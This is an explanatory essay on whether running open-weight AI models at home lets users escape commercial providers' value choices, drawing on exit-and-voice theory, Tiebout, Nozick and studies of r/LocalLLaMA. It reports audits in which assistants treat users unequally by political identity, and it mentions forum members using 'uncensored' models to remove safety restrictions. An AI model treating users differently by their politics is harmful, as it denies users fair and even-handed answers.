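# Running your own open-weight AI model as a way out of providers' value choices

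## Exit, sorting and open-weight models: the background

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Parameters are the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers. Most people use AI through a service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The company behind the service keeps the parameters on its own servers and decides which requests the assistant declines, how it frames disputed questions and whose standards it follows. Those decisions make up the service's value regime. Self-hosting, or running a model on hardware the user owns or controls, seems to offer a way out of that regime. People disagree about how much of the regime it lets users escape and who is able to do it.

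*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports an experiment with 7,500 scripted conversations on five topics with six assistants, in which the users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, gave a position to strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and to almost no one else, though its answers did not shift towards those users' views. Suppose a woman who supports legal abortion asks Claude for its position three times, and it declines each time. She could accept an assistant that stays out of politics, but she objects to this one because it answers other people.

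She can put up with it, or complain to Anthropic, privately or publicly. She can switch to another company's assistant, though on the same question OpenAI's GPT matched its position to whoever was asking, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. She can use an open-weight model on a third company's website, or download one and run it herself, and she can also retrain it on answers she considers fair. With a great deal of money, she could train her own model.

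Other users would have different complaints. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants rated AI responses to 200 prompts from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, but the gap varied by issue, and on a few issues conservatives approved more of most models' answers. Someone who dislikes how an assistant handles one topic may be content with how it handles others.

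### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for such choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Exit is a quiet market response that signals something is wrong. Voice is political, takes effort and can turn into a fight, but it also explains what the problem is. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work.

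Easy exit can weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, a publicly funded school declines, and the parents who care most about quality and can pay for private schools move their children there. The parents who remain may notice the decline just as well but cannot afford to leave. The school loses its sharpest critics and has little reason to improve, since its funding does not depend on them. Exit can also strengthen voice. In East Germany in 1989, growing emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Both patterns are relevant to AI because the users who can run and retrain a model are probably also the ones best able to tell a company what is wrong with its product.

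Hirschman later qualified his comparison. In an essay that reused the title of his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had considered exit generally costless, except where loyalty is present, and voice typically costly. The claim about exit is doubtful for online services. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, draws on research about switching costs to argue that the existence of other models does not by itself give a long-term user a workable alternative. Habits and working methods built around one model may not transfer to another.

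Wu's case, the protest over GPT-4o, also shows what voice can achieve. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Petitions and angry posts followed under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of the early posts, which came from only 381 accounts. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and others were attached to it as a companion, but posts that described a choice taken away were also more likely to speak of users' rights, though this is only a correlation. Wu reports that the head of ChatGPT later confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a conversation on sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February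 2026, about six months after bringing it back, with roughly two weeks' notice.

No form of exit would have let those users keep what they valued, because the weights of GPT-4o stayed with OpenAI. The plainest difference with open weights is that a developer cannot recall them after release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report*. They raise this mainly as a danger, but it is what attracts users who fear losing a model.

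### Tiebout's towns

Exit can punish a bad supplier. If suppliers differ enough, it may also sort people into the arrangements they prefer without a vote. The classic version of this idea is in Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956).

Tiebout was addressing a problem in public finance. To provide the right amount of policing or parkland, a government has to know how much people want it, but a rational citizen will understate his wishes in the hope of enjoying the park while avoiding the tax. Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that no market-type mechanism could determine the amount. Tiebout replied that many public goods are local, so a family leaving the city can compare suburbs by their schools, beaches, parks and taxes, then move to the one that suits it best. The move reveals the family's preferences much as a purchase reveals a shopper's.

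His model rests on seven assumptions. Four of them matter most for AI:

- People can move freely to the community that suits them.
- They know how communities differ, and act on it.
- They have a large number of communities to choose from.
- What one community provides neither helps nor harms its neighbours.

A fifth assumption is that everyone lives on dividends, so jobs don't affect where people live. The remaining two are that each town has a best size, which might be 13,000 residents for a town with a 500-yard beach, and that towns below or above that size try to attract or shed people. These two have little counterpart in software, since downloading a file leaves it intact for the next person.

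Tiebout knew that the assumptions were strong. He wrote that the more it costs to move, the worse the match between people and services. He favoured some integration where spillovers are large. For example, a town suffers when the next town enforces the law badly, which is one reason for having state police and the FBI. He also considered an extreme case with unlimited communities, in which each voter could become his own municipal government, and dismissed it as "not even a first approximation of reality". He was surely right about towns, but the extreme case is much less absurd for AI models, because someone who retrains a downloaded model to her own taste is in effect her own municipal government.

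Later economists strongly criticized the theory. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) built a rigorous version with a stable outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. This result requires very special assumptions that make local public goods nearly private. When Bewley relaxed them, the stable outcome could disappear or become wasteful. This criticism may weaken the AI version less than the original, because an assistant's answer to one user is already close to a private good, at least until it affects somebody else.

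*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that markets do not need every consumer to be well informed, because a minority that shops around puts pressure on suppliers and everyone benefits. If the same holds for AI, a few demanding users could improve the terms for the many who never compare models. Hirschman's school example suggests the opposite, that the demanding few would leave and the rest would lose their advocates. The outcome depends largely on whether the provider still hopes to win back the people who leave.

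### From towns to value regimes

Applied to AI, Tiebout's model replaces towns with value regimes. Each model or service offers a bundle of refusals, framings and rules at some price. Users switch models instead of moving, and their distribution across models reflects what they want. Market federalism over model values is the idea that this competition can serve AI users as a federation of differing jurisdictions serves its residents. It adapts Tiebout's assumptions to AI: switching is easy, users can tell what values a model has, enough models really differ, and one person's choice does not harm others. Whether these assumptions hold is an empirical question.

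Formal work on AI markets adds a condition that Tiebout did not need to spell out. Take a user whose utility function *u* scores how good each outcome is for her, and *k* providers with utility functions *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, none of which matches hers. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) describes an earlier result for a market with one such user. Competition can serve her even when every provider is badly misaligned with her, provided that

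*u* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₖ*u*ₖ, with every λ zero or greater.

Some blend of the providers' aims has to match hers. A blend may suit her if one company's assistant is too blunt and another's is too timid, but not if all of them are too timid. The 2026 paper extends the analysis to many users with different aims, and distinguishes providers that can commit to different conversation rules for different users from those that must offer everyone the same model.

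*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) tested the premise with a simple simulation. A language model reworded a prompt that stood for the human's values, producing a set of slightly distorted "AIs". On every dataset, the best blend of these AIs came substantially closer to the human than the best single AI did. This is encouraging, but rewording probably produces errors in many different directions, which tend to cancel when blended. Blending would not cancel a lean that most providers share, like the one that *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* measured.

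Models do differ in other respects. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on cases where two values conflict and sorted the responses into 26 value categories. In many categories, the models differed clearly by provider. In others, provider was a poor predictor, but individual models differed by as much as a factor of 4.5.

People already sort themselves among AI models to some extent. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans chose Grok more often than Democrats did and Democrats chose Claude more often, even when accurate answers earned them money. In Tiebout's model, each town's bundle stays fixed while residents choose where to live, but AI companies train their models on what users like. The researchers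 fine-tuned pairs of identical models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. One copy learned from simulated feedback that was 90 percent Democratic, the other from feedback that was 90 percent Republican. Depending on the model family, the two copies then disagreed on 12 to 41 percent of new survey questions that divide the parties. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test and does not describe today's audiences, but the result suggests that users who sort themselves among AI models may change what is available, even for people who did not want to switch.

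### Where values enter a commercial service

Whether leaving a provider frees a user from something she objects to depends on where it comes from. A commercial assistant consists of a model and the systems a company builds around it, and the company makes value choices at five layers.

The first is training data. In pre-training, the long opening phase, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Whoever assembles the collection decides which sources, languages and viewpoints it contains.

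Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant and sets most of its manner, refusals and stances. As Timoneda describes it, developers first show the model prompts paired with good responses, and as few as a thousand pairs can teach it to follow instructions in general. Then human raters rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score well with that second model. Written rules guide this work, such as the Model Spec published by OpenAI and the "constitution" published by Anthropic. Someone has to decide which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion.

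The other three layers lie outside the model. The provider places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before anything the user types. Filters can block a request before it reaches the model or alter an answer before the user sees it. The provider also sets usage rules for what customers may do and decides when to replace or retire a model.

Training data and post-training shape a model's weights, so their effects remain when a user downloads it. Hidden instructions, filters and usage rules are part of the provider's service and don't come with the download. Users can rarely tell which of these causes a behavior they object to, because developers disclose only part of the process. Timoneda cites an audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Running the model on its own would close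 that gap if a filter caused it, but not if training did.

Providers also change these layers over time. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. People who run a model from their own disk decide whether and when to change it.

### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. At the first level, the public has no access to the model. At the second, people can use it through an app, and at the third, through a programming interface. The fourth level lets customers fine-tune the model through an interface while it stays on the company's servers. The fifth is open-weight release, which lets people run the model on their own computers. Only the last two levels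 add the training data and code, with restrictions on use at the sixth and none at the seventh.

The Open Source Initiative, which has long judged which software counts as open source, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Voss explains in *The Model You Cannot Fork* that a model qualifies only if it comes with its parameters, the code that trains and runs it, and a description of the training data detailed enough for an expert to build a roughly equivalent model. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none includes the data description the definition requires. Fuller releases do exist, and Mozilla points to one from a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

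A good licence does not make up for missing data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that five of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative approves, but adds that this alone does not satisfy the Initiative's definition. Mistral, a French company, released its Large 3 model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models is more restrictive. It includes an acceptable-use policy and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

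Someone who leaves a provider over its values can run an open-weight model and alter it. Without the training recipe, though, she cannot look up what data it was trained on or what behavior its trainers rewarded, so she has to test it to discover its leanings.

### Five degrees of exit

Leaving a provider is a matter of degree. The table sets out five, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Degree of exit | What falls away | What stays, or takes its place |
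|---|---|---|
| Switch provider | All five layers of the old provider's choices | Another provider's training data, post-training, hidden instructions, filters and usage rules |
| Use a hosted open model (a third party runs it and the user reaches it over the internet) | The old provider's choices, and the service layers of the model's developer | The developer's training data and post-training; the licence; any instructions, filters and rules the host adds |
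| Self-host it unchanged | Every company's hidden instructions, filters and service rules, and the risk of forced updates or retirement | The developer's training data and post-training; the licence |
| Self-host and fine-tune it | The same, and as much of the developer's post-training as the new training overrides | The developer's training data; whatever post-training survives; the licence |
| Train a model from scratch | All five layers | The leanings of whatever texts the new trainer collects |

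Hosted open models are already popular. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. A user who switches from an American company's model to a hosted open one may well get a model whose values a Chinese company chose.

Self-hosting an unchanged model removes the provider's service but keeps the model's training, which could disappoint the woman who wanted a straight answer about abortion. When Timoneda tested Gemma, whose weights Google offers for download, it refused everyone. The test used a deployed system, so some of the refusals may have come from the service around the model. Any that came from the weights would persist when she ran the model herself. To remove them, she would have to attempt realignment, which is fine-tuning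 meant to replace a model's original values with its new owner's. How well that works depends on what stays in the weights. Fine-tuning through a closed company's interface does not count as exit, because the company keeps the weights and can still enforce its rules.

Almost no individual can train a model near the frontier from scratch. Voss cites estimates of about $192 million for the training run of Google's Gemini Ultra and about $1 billion for the most expensive run of early 2027. Smaller models cost far less, but the Swiss model still required a public consortium with supercomputers.

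## The view that running your own model is the fullest exit

A downloaded model makes most people about as independent of providers as they can be, and defenders of self-hosting think that is enough. The model's maker cannot change, withdraw or monitor the copy, so its owner can keep using the same version for years. The owner can also run it offline and set the standards it follows.

According to an essay from Blockchain Commons, an organisation that works on digital identity under people's own control, Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer to comply with a US national-security order. The disruption was small because the models were only days old and Anthropic's others kept running. But the essay's author, who helped write an early security protocol for the internet, was alarmed that a government could switch off a leading model for everyone. The author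 argues that if a capability depends on someone's approval, people have permission to use it but no right to it. The essay quotes Ahmad Osman, an AI researcher who moderates r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models at home: "Claude is not your agent. Claude is Anthropic's agent, rented to you." Both the author and Osman want people to own the model and the hardware instead.

As with GPT-4o, self-hosting would not have helped anyone who wanted Fable 5 in particular. Those customers could only have run a different model, though no order to Anthropic could have affected it.

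An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly suggests that holding the weights may matter more over time. Developers used to keep much of a model's personality in places where customers could see and edit it. According to Drew Breunig, a developer cited in the essay, each new version of the leading models moves more of that personality into the weights, where nobody outside the company can change it. If he is right, custom instructions and settings will give customers less control over time. People who hold the weights can still retrain them, but few seem to. Addy Osmani, who read a draft of the essay, replied that almost nobody he works with modifies weights, although they constantly rewrite the software around the model.

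Raffel (2025), a machine-learning researcher, hopes for something more ambitious than an unchanged copy. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, he complains that providers withdraw versions people rely on and hide how their systems reason, remember and use feedback. He would like to own a "Colin model", trained on his own writing and preferences. Closed services imitate this by summarising a user's past conversations, but he suspects that fine-tuning a local model could do it much better. His motive is also economic, because if employers could use a person's model only by working with her, the model would make her more valuable to them instead of replacing her. This would work only if nobody could steal the model, and Raffel admits that local models without this personal training might do little to protect jobs.

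### The argument from consent

These writers all want control for the person who leaves. There is also an argument about the people who stay. Put in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A provider makes value choices for a great many people who never voted for it. If it has any authority to do so, the authority comes from their agreement.
2. Agreement counts for more when the person could have refused. Blockchain Commons goes further: "Without the ability to walk away, consent collapses into coercion."
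3. Switching providers lets a user refuse one company's values, but only by accepting another's, and the new company can also change its rules or close her account.
4. With open weights she can refuse every company's service. She needs nobody's permission to go on using a copy she already has.
5. So when people who could run their own model stay with a provider, they agree to its values in a stronger sense than they could before.

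"Coercion" is too strong a word for most of today's users, who could do without a chatbot. It fits better where an employer or school requires a particular assistant, though a private model at home doesn't help much there. Osman answers that AI is turning into infrastructure, and that control over access then becomes "a social bottleneck". The harder it gets to live without AI, the more the argument depends on a real alternative to the companies that sell it.

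The legal scholar Ilya Somin offers another reason to prefer leaving to complaining. In *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (2012), he compares moving between jurisdictions with voting at the ballot box and points out that a person's decision to move is very likely to affect the outcome. Likewise, someone who downloads a model decides which one she uses, whereas her complaint to OpenAI would be one of a great many.

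Step 5 covers only people who have the option of running their own model, and what counts as having it is unclear. Anyone with an internet connection is allowed to download an open-weight model. Far fewer people have a suitable computer, know that such models exist and can get one working. Political theorists who write about exit disagree on whether this difference matters.

### What an exit needs in order to confer legitimacy

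The best-known libertarian account is Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick doubted that any one kind of society could suit everybody, or that anyone could design it in advance even if one could. He preferred a framework in which people start, join and leave communities as they like, abandoning those they find defective, so the better ones gain members. Communities within the framework can be strict. A kibbutz, for example, may insist on equal sharing and refuse to exempt a member who wants to keep more, because she has no right to the others' help in living differently among them. Similarly, an AI provider may refuse to let a customer switch off its values, as long as she can leave.

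Nozick argues that a choice between few options is still voluntary if everyone who narrowed the options had a right to do so. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two must marry each other or stay single. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because the others had a right to marry as they did. By this test, people already accept ChatGPT's terms voluntarily, whether or not open models exist, provided that nobody wrongfully removed the alternatives. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that users' consent is weak unless they can run their own model.

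He is more useful on communities that change. He thought it was fair to tell someone not to join a community she dislikes, but harsher to tell her to leave once she has settled and made friends there. His remedy is to let members insist, when they join, on a contract that compensates them if the community later departs from an agreed structure. The users who protested over GPT-4o had no such protection, which a saved copy of a model provides more simply than a contract would.

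Nozick concedes that real communities differ from his ideal. Finding out about alternatives takes effort, moving costs money, and some communities may try to keep their members ignorant. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that in the ideal version, if nobody leaves a community, its members must consider it the best one that could last. When leaving is difficult or expensive, they may stay because a better community isn't worth the trouble of moving. Bader concludes that staying shows approval only if nobody forces people to stay and leaving involves no expense or difficulty.

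This is a serious problem for step 5. Self-hosting takes money and effort, so the fact that most people stay with a provider is little evidence that they accept its values. But hardly any real choice would meet Bader's condition. A more modest version seems right: the cheaper and easier it becomes to run a model, the more a decision to stay with a provider suggests acceptance of its values.

Chandran Kukathas sets a lower standard for the freedom to leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a collection of associations, like islands in a sea of mutual toleration. The freedom to leave an association follows from the freedom to associate. An association may be illiberal, and a member may lose a great deal by leaving, but she is free in the sense that concerns him if nobody stops her. By this standard, any provider that lets customers close their accounts already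 has all the legitimacy that exit can give. Self-hosting gives people another option but doesn't make existing providers more legitimate.

Kukathas and Nozick also disagree about the framework. Nozick equates it with a minimal state, whose central authority would enforce each person's right to leave. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* notes that Kukathas expressly denies this. The question matters less with open weights, because someone who has the model file needs no authority to enforce her right to leave a provider.

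The political theorist Mark Warren sets the most demanding standard for exit, because he considers people's capacity to leave as well as their right to. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that democrats should care about exit as much as votes, because it can easily give power to people who have no effective voice. Abandoned Footnotes' *Exit, Voice, and Democracy* (2011), a blog post on his article, explains his idea of enabled exit. A worker may be legally free to quit a bad job, but a guaranteed minimum income or a policy of full employment makes quitting much easier. By the same reasoning, a free download is not enough to enable exit from an AI provider. If a woman cannot afford the computer or follow the instructions, the existence of open weights does not mean that she consents to the provider's value choices by using ChatGPT.

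Warren's standard fits the consent argument best, because the argument depends on what a person could actually have done. It is also the hardest standard for the argument's defenders to meet. The blog post objects that Warren treats enabled exit as something the state has to provide, and argues that there is no reason other people could not provide it. This makes the standard look a little easier to meet, and volunteers on r/LocalLLaMA have been trying to provide that help.

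### What the people who run their own models want

In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues studied the forum from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. After removing bots, deleted items and trivial replies, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. Software grouped the posts by similarity into 56 topics, and the researchers chose 23 relevant to their questions. From the most-commented threads in those topics, they took 55 posts about openness and the reasons for using open models, and 79 about how members build things. They left out threads that dealt only with closed models, operating-system problems or particular hardware. One researcher then labelled the comments by theme, and the team met regularly to challenge the labels.

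The paper gives inconsistent figures for its sample. One passage reports 134 posts (the sum of 55 and 79) and 2,270 comments. Another reports 124 posts and 14,813 comments, written by 5,647 people. The lower comment figure may cover only the comments that the researcher labelled, but the paper doesn't explain this or the ten missing posts. The themes are still informative, but percentages of users calculated from them would be unreliable.

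Members wanted control over their data and their tools. One objected to sending code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Another used models to support therapy and ran them locally to protect patients. Members also wanted stability. An early ChatGPT user said that updates made without their consent had broken established ways of working "countless times", and others disliked getting different answers to the same prompt. Some just wanted to experiment without usage charges.

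Others wanted to escape filters they considered paternalistic. They compared a model restricted for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut" and used "uncensored" versions for horror stories and erotic role-play. They wanted to set their own standards, much as in the consent argument. The researchers point out that writers on AI safety usually treat the ease of removing a model's restrictions, which these users valued, as a danger.

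However, the comments were more often about tinkering, cost and privacy than about freedom from filters. The researchers applied labels for tinkering and building tools 284 times, for cost 144 times and for privacy 129 times. They labelled 34 comments as about censorship and 42 as about role-play. These counts come from popular threads, and a long argument about one subject could inflate its count. Even so, they suggest that most people on the forum did not leave commercial services over how those services handle contested questions. A woman who downloaded a model because Claude would not give her its position on abortion would probably be unusual among them.

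Inconvenience was the main deterrent. One member could run Firefox at home without trouble and could not see why a language model should be harder, but gave up on installing one, calling it "a usability nightmare". Members also thought open models generally lagged behind closed ones, especially in languages other than English and Chinese. A Finnish speaker knew of only about one open-weight model that was good at Finnish, and it was far too large for an ordinary computer.

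Members gave two cost comparisons with opposite results, largely because only the second included the price of the machine. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) cost $20 in electricity at home, against $400 through the cheapest online service. Another estimated that a laptop with Apple's M4 chip would have to run a small model non-stop for six years before it worked out cheaper than using an OpenAI model. Running a model locally therefore looked cheap to people who already owned the equipment and had a lot of text to process, but expensive to anyone buying a computer for the purpose. Both figures predate February 2025 and are a poor guide to present prices.

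Many members therefore didn't leave completely. One used local models for anything sensitive and ChatGPT for quick answers to unimportant questions. Partial exit is hard to reconcile with the consent argument, in which a person either accepts or refuses a provider's values. But partial exit may well be sensible for someone who objects to those values on only a few subjects.

The forum also made leaving easier for others, as Warren's standard calls for. When one member released a fine-tuned model but could not afford to train larger versions, others donated computing power, produced versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them in compressed form for people with weaker machines. Another member built PocketPal, an app that runs models on a phone, and published its code after others encouraged it. No government organised any of this, but it mostly helped people who had already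 found the forum. One member predicted that local models would never become popular because casual users care more about convenience than privacy.

The sample has other limits. Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male, and the researchers knew almost nothing about who the members were. The data also end days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled the best closed ones, so the complaints about quality are about an earlier generation of models.

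### Freedom that depends on a gift

One objection to this claim of independence is that people can run their own models only because large companies spent enormous sums training them and then gave away the weights. Relying on these companies looks very much like needing the permission that Blockchain Commons objects to.

Lee and colleagues report that members of r/LocalLLaMA recognized Meta's business reasons for releasing Llama and discussed them at length. A company can gain by making one product free if this raises demand for the other things it sells. Outside developers also built tools around Llama that Meta never had to pay for. Some members thought that companies released weights partly to get ahead of regulation, since laws are hard to enforce once copies are everywhere. Members did not regard these motives as sinister. They argued that both sides benefited as long as companies kept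 contributing and users kept building, whatever anyone's intentions. "It's not like Meta owes it to anyone," one wrote, asking others to be more grateful for what they had received for free.

Purists on the forum wanted the training data and code too. Pragmatists replied that hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training, so the weights were the part worth having. Many also considered companies' licence restrictions harmless, because the commercial limits were far higher than an individual or ordinary business was likely to reach.

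The members' reply is convincing for models that people already have. A company's motives for releasing a model don't affect what people can do with their copies, and self-interest may be a more reliable reason to keep releasing models than generosity. The reply is less convincing for future models, because a company that releases weights for business reasons can stop when those reasons change. People could keep using their old models without anyone's approval, but they would still depend on someone else to release a better one. Raffel worries that rising training costs will make such releases harder to justify, and wants governments to fund open models.

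## The view that only a few can leave, and what should follow

People who run a model at home still depend on companies for the next release, but most people never run one at all. Some critics of self-hosting argue that an exit requiring money and technical skill is a privilege, and that its existence does not justify a provider's hold over people who cannot use it. As a remedy, some want the public to have a say in the values that providers build in, while others think people should pool their resources and leave together.

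Both groups are complaining about the difficulty of running and retraining a model, which is the kind of exit the consent argument relied on. Neither group has to claim that anyone is stuck with one company. Moving from Claude to Gemini takes a few minutes and no skill.

### A right that some people cannot use

Political theorists had this dispute about religious and cultural groups long before it arose about AI. Kukathas held that a member is free as long as nobody stops her from leaving. Susan Moller Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, objected that a right to leave means little unless people can realistically use it. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early and grow up believing that their place is at home, so the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Okin added that many of them value the group and want to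 be treated fairly within it rather than leave, and a right of exit doesn't give them that.

Warren's idea of enabled exit already covers people who cannot use a free download. Okin's remark about members who want to stay also applies to AI. The woman who asked Claude about abortion may like everything else about Claude. She wants it to treat her as it treats conservatives, and running a different model at home won't change how Claude treats her.

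Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, argues that theorists tend to assume everyone has roughly the same capacity to leave. A person who has a right of exit can use it only if she is able to question the culture that formed her and then act against it. The three theorists Fagan discusses all consider the right necessary to protect people from oppressive groups, but only Kukathas also considers it sufficient.

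Kukathas argues in his defence that many of the activities people cherish most came to them by whim or accident, so an unexamined life is not necessarily an oppressed one. This seems right about AI too. A man who has used ChatGPT for years without thinking about its values is probably not oppressed, but that doesn't mean he has authorised those values.

The comparison with closed communities exaggerates how much people lose by leaving. A woman who leaves a strict sect may lose her family and her home, while someone who gives up an assistant usually loses some convenience, although a few GPT-4o users felt that they had lost a companion. Staying also normally does little harm to each person. The critics' case depends more on how many people use the same few assistants and have no practical way to change them.

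### What openness was expected to do

Companies that release models often say they are democratising AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separated four meanings of the phrase: helping more people use AI, helping more people build it, sharing the profits, and sharing influence over how companies and governments develop, release and restrict it. They argued that the first three are matters of access, and that wider access is good only if the people it affects would want it. They therefore put shared influence, or democratic governance, above the rest.

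Self-hosting helps with use and development but does much less for governance, because a person who runs her own model decides only for herself. The decision to release a model may not be democratic either. Stability AI, an unelected company, decided to give away its image generator. Emad Mostaque, then its head, defended the decision by saying he opposed letting "a centralised, unelected entity" control the most powerful technology in the world. Seger and colleagues, who quote him, point out that he did not say who should make such a decision.

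Researchers used the word "democratisation" just as loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) looked at papers on language technology and machine learning that used the term, and found that 59 percent never explained how democratisation would happen and 75 percent never gave a purpose for it. The stated purposes were mainly wider access and use, especially for people without expertise.

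Widder, West and Whittaker made a harsher case in *Open (For Business)* (2023; a later version appeared in *Nature* as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, 2024). They granted that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend a released model. But they argued that a handful of large companies controlled the computing power, the data and much of the software that everyone else built with, and could profit from the improvements outsiders made for free. They concluded that openness alone left power as concentrated as before.

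These papers describe an earlier market. When Meta released its first Llama model in early 2023, it limited access to approved researchers, and the public got the weights only because someone leaked them a week later. Chinese developers now supply many of the most popular open models, so whether good ones are available to download no longer depends on a few American companies. People can also use the largest ones through a host, without buying the hardware. But Widder and colleagues still seem to be right that the few organisations that can afford to train such models decide what goes into them.

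### Who leaves first

Hirschman's book grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which performed badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the customers most likely to complain were businesses with cargo to ship, and they had quickly moved to trucks. This left the railways without their loudest critics, and the managers didn't much mind the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidised the railways.

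The lesson that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* draws from the declining school also applies to AI providers. A provider's most valuable critics are the people who try the same question in several wordings, notice when an update changes the answer, and can make a good guess at the cause. Other users may be just as unhappy, but their complaints are less likely to show the company what to fix.

A provider might be relieved to see its critics leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want to create some limited opportunities for exit for people whose voice could be uncomfortable. Google could benefit in this way, whether or not it means to, because it sells access to Gemini and gives away Gemma. For example, a novelist tired of Gemini's refusals can retrain Gemma and stop writing angry posts about Gemini.

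Hirschman also considered how this pattern affects a disadvantaged group. He wrote that Americans traditionally thought of success as leaving, with a person who rises moving to better and better neighbourhoods and taking hardly anyone but their immediate family. The black power movement rejected this model because it removed promising people from the group without improving life for the rest. Hirschman suggested that the upper classes may be safer if they admit a talented few than if they admit nobody, and gave the example of Tokugawa Japan, where some upper-class families adopted gifted children from lower classes. Self-hosting could have a similar but milder effect if technically able users opt out and the default assistant stays the same for everyone else.

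He did not conclude that talented people should stay where they are. He thought that in practice an oppressed group is likely to need both exit and voice to advance.

Exit can therefore either help or harm the people who stay. It weakens voice if the best critics leave, lose interest in the service, and take too little money with them for the provider to notice. This is probably true of a few thousand hobbyists who cancel their subscriptions, since a company the size of OpenAI can easily do without them.

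A customer's threat to leave makes her complaints more effective if the provider needs her business and believes she would go. It also helps if she explains what would make her stay. A bank with thousands of staff using one assistant can make such a threat, and a good open-weight model makes it more believable even if the bank never downloads the model. A single subscriber can't make an effective threat unless many others threaten to leave over the same issue.

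Making it slightly easier to leave may not help, then, and could make matters worse. A provider has to worry about every dissatisfied user if leaving is almost effortless. Users have good reason to organise when they cannot leave at all, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which they could not run themselves. Self-hosting falls between these cases because it is too much trouble for most people but easy enough to attract some of those who might otherwise have led a protest.

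Evidence from other services only partly supports Hirschman. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, by Beard, Macher and Mayo, shows that in theory more competition could either raise or lower the number of complaints. But its data on complaints about local telephone service in the United States gave considerable support to his conjecture that people complain less when they have somewhere else to go. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, by Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), studied about four million Twitter messages to or about American airlines. Complaints rose when service got worse, and rose more for airlines with a large share of the flights in a market. Passengers in those markets have fewer alternatives, but they may also complain because they expect to deal with the same airline again and think it will care.

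*Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021), an experiment on British health care, found no such effect. Researchers asked participants to imagine that their family doctor's service had declined, and randomly gave them zero, one or four other practices to choose from. The number of alternatives made no difference to whether people said they would complain. However, participants were more satisfied and less inclined to leave if the practice acknowledged the decline and promised to do better.

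This counts against the simple idea that people speak up less when they have a choice, but not against Hirschman's warning that the most demanding people leave first. Random assignment gave demanding and undemanding patients the same options, whereas outside an experiment the demanding ones are more likely to look for alternatives.

All three studies also concern services whose users mostly agree on what counts as worse, such as a late flight. But people who object to how an assistant handles abortion want very different things from it, so a provider that lost its most articulate critics might be losing contradictory advice. People also don't always stop complaining when they leave. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA kept using ChatGPT for some tasks, which gave them a reason to keep criticizing it, and the forum gave them a place to share their experiences.

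### Giving the public a say

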